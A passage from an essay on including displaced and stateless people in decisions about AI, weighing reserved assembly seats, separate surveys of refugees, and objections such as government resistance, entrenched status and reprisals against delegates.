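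Ten reserved places would move a vote by 4 points if the displaced members' support differed from everyone else's by 40 points. Their arguments could matter more than their votes, because if the assembly split into ten discussion groups, each could include someone who had been displaced. The organisers could also copy France's citizens' convention on the end of life, which gave the minority opinion equal speaking time and equal space in the final recommendations.

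A separate sample gives displaced people the least power of the six designs, but it could reach many who would never apply for a seat. The company should publish the results next to those of its general survey. With 385 displaced respondents and 1,000 others, a gap of more than about six percentage points between the two groups would be unlikely to be due to chance. To give displaced people a modest form of standing, the company could promise in advance to explain any decision that went against their majority view when the gap was that large.

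### Objections to reserved seats

Other minorities could ask for the same treatment, and if 20 groups each received five places in an assembly of 100, no places would be left for the general lottery. Reserved seats should therefore depend on the subject of the decision. Displaced people need them when the subject is asylum software or disputed nationality, but not when it is copyright. Many groups without reserved seats can also act through their votes or their own government. People living under dictatorships often cannot, and they far outnumber refugees. But because they are so numerous, a fair worldwide sample will include many of them, whereas it may include no stateless people.

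Some governments would resist. A state that has driven people out won't want them to speak at the UN, and a host state may not want them to discuss its camps. The best response is to start where those states have no veto. Canada can choose its own adviser, and an AI company can survey refugees in countries that allow it. Such examples might make a reserved delegation seem more normal by the time the General Assembly reviews the Dialogue in September 2027. They would do little for a Rohingya refugee whose main complaint is about Bangladesh's database, because Bangladesh would still control the data and access to the camps.

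A permanent seat might also entrench a status that people want to leave. Its holders could come to want to remain "refugee representatives", and a government might use the seat as a reason to refuse citizenship. Fixed terms would limit the first problem, and holders who gained citizenship could be allowed to keep their places so that nobody had to choose between the two. The seat's rules could also state that it does not replace citizenship or a vote. William, who fled Angola at seven, has waited in Zambia for more than 50 years without any such seat, so the lack of one does not guarantee quick naturalisation.

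The risk of reprisals is harder to address. A delegate who criticises her host state could lose her residence permit, and the government she fled could punish relatives who stayed behind. Organisers can let delegates speak under another name, keep them out of photographs and plan routes that avoid countries where they would be in danger. They can also have someone at less risk deliver a delegate's statement. Anonymity makes it harder for refugees to hold a delegate to account, so the organisation that chose her should know her identity and report back on her behalf.

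No organiser can protect participants' relatives in Myanmar or Darfur from reprisals. People should be free to decide whether to accept that risk, but they can do so only if they know about it beforehand and have a less visible way to take part. For example, a woman in the Kutupalong refugee camp might choose to answer an anonymous survey and let a cousin with a Canadian passport speak in New York.
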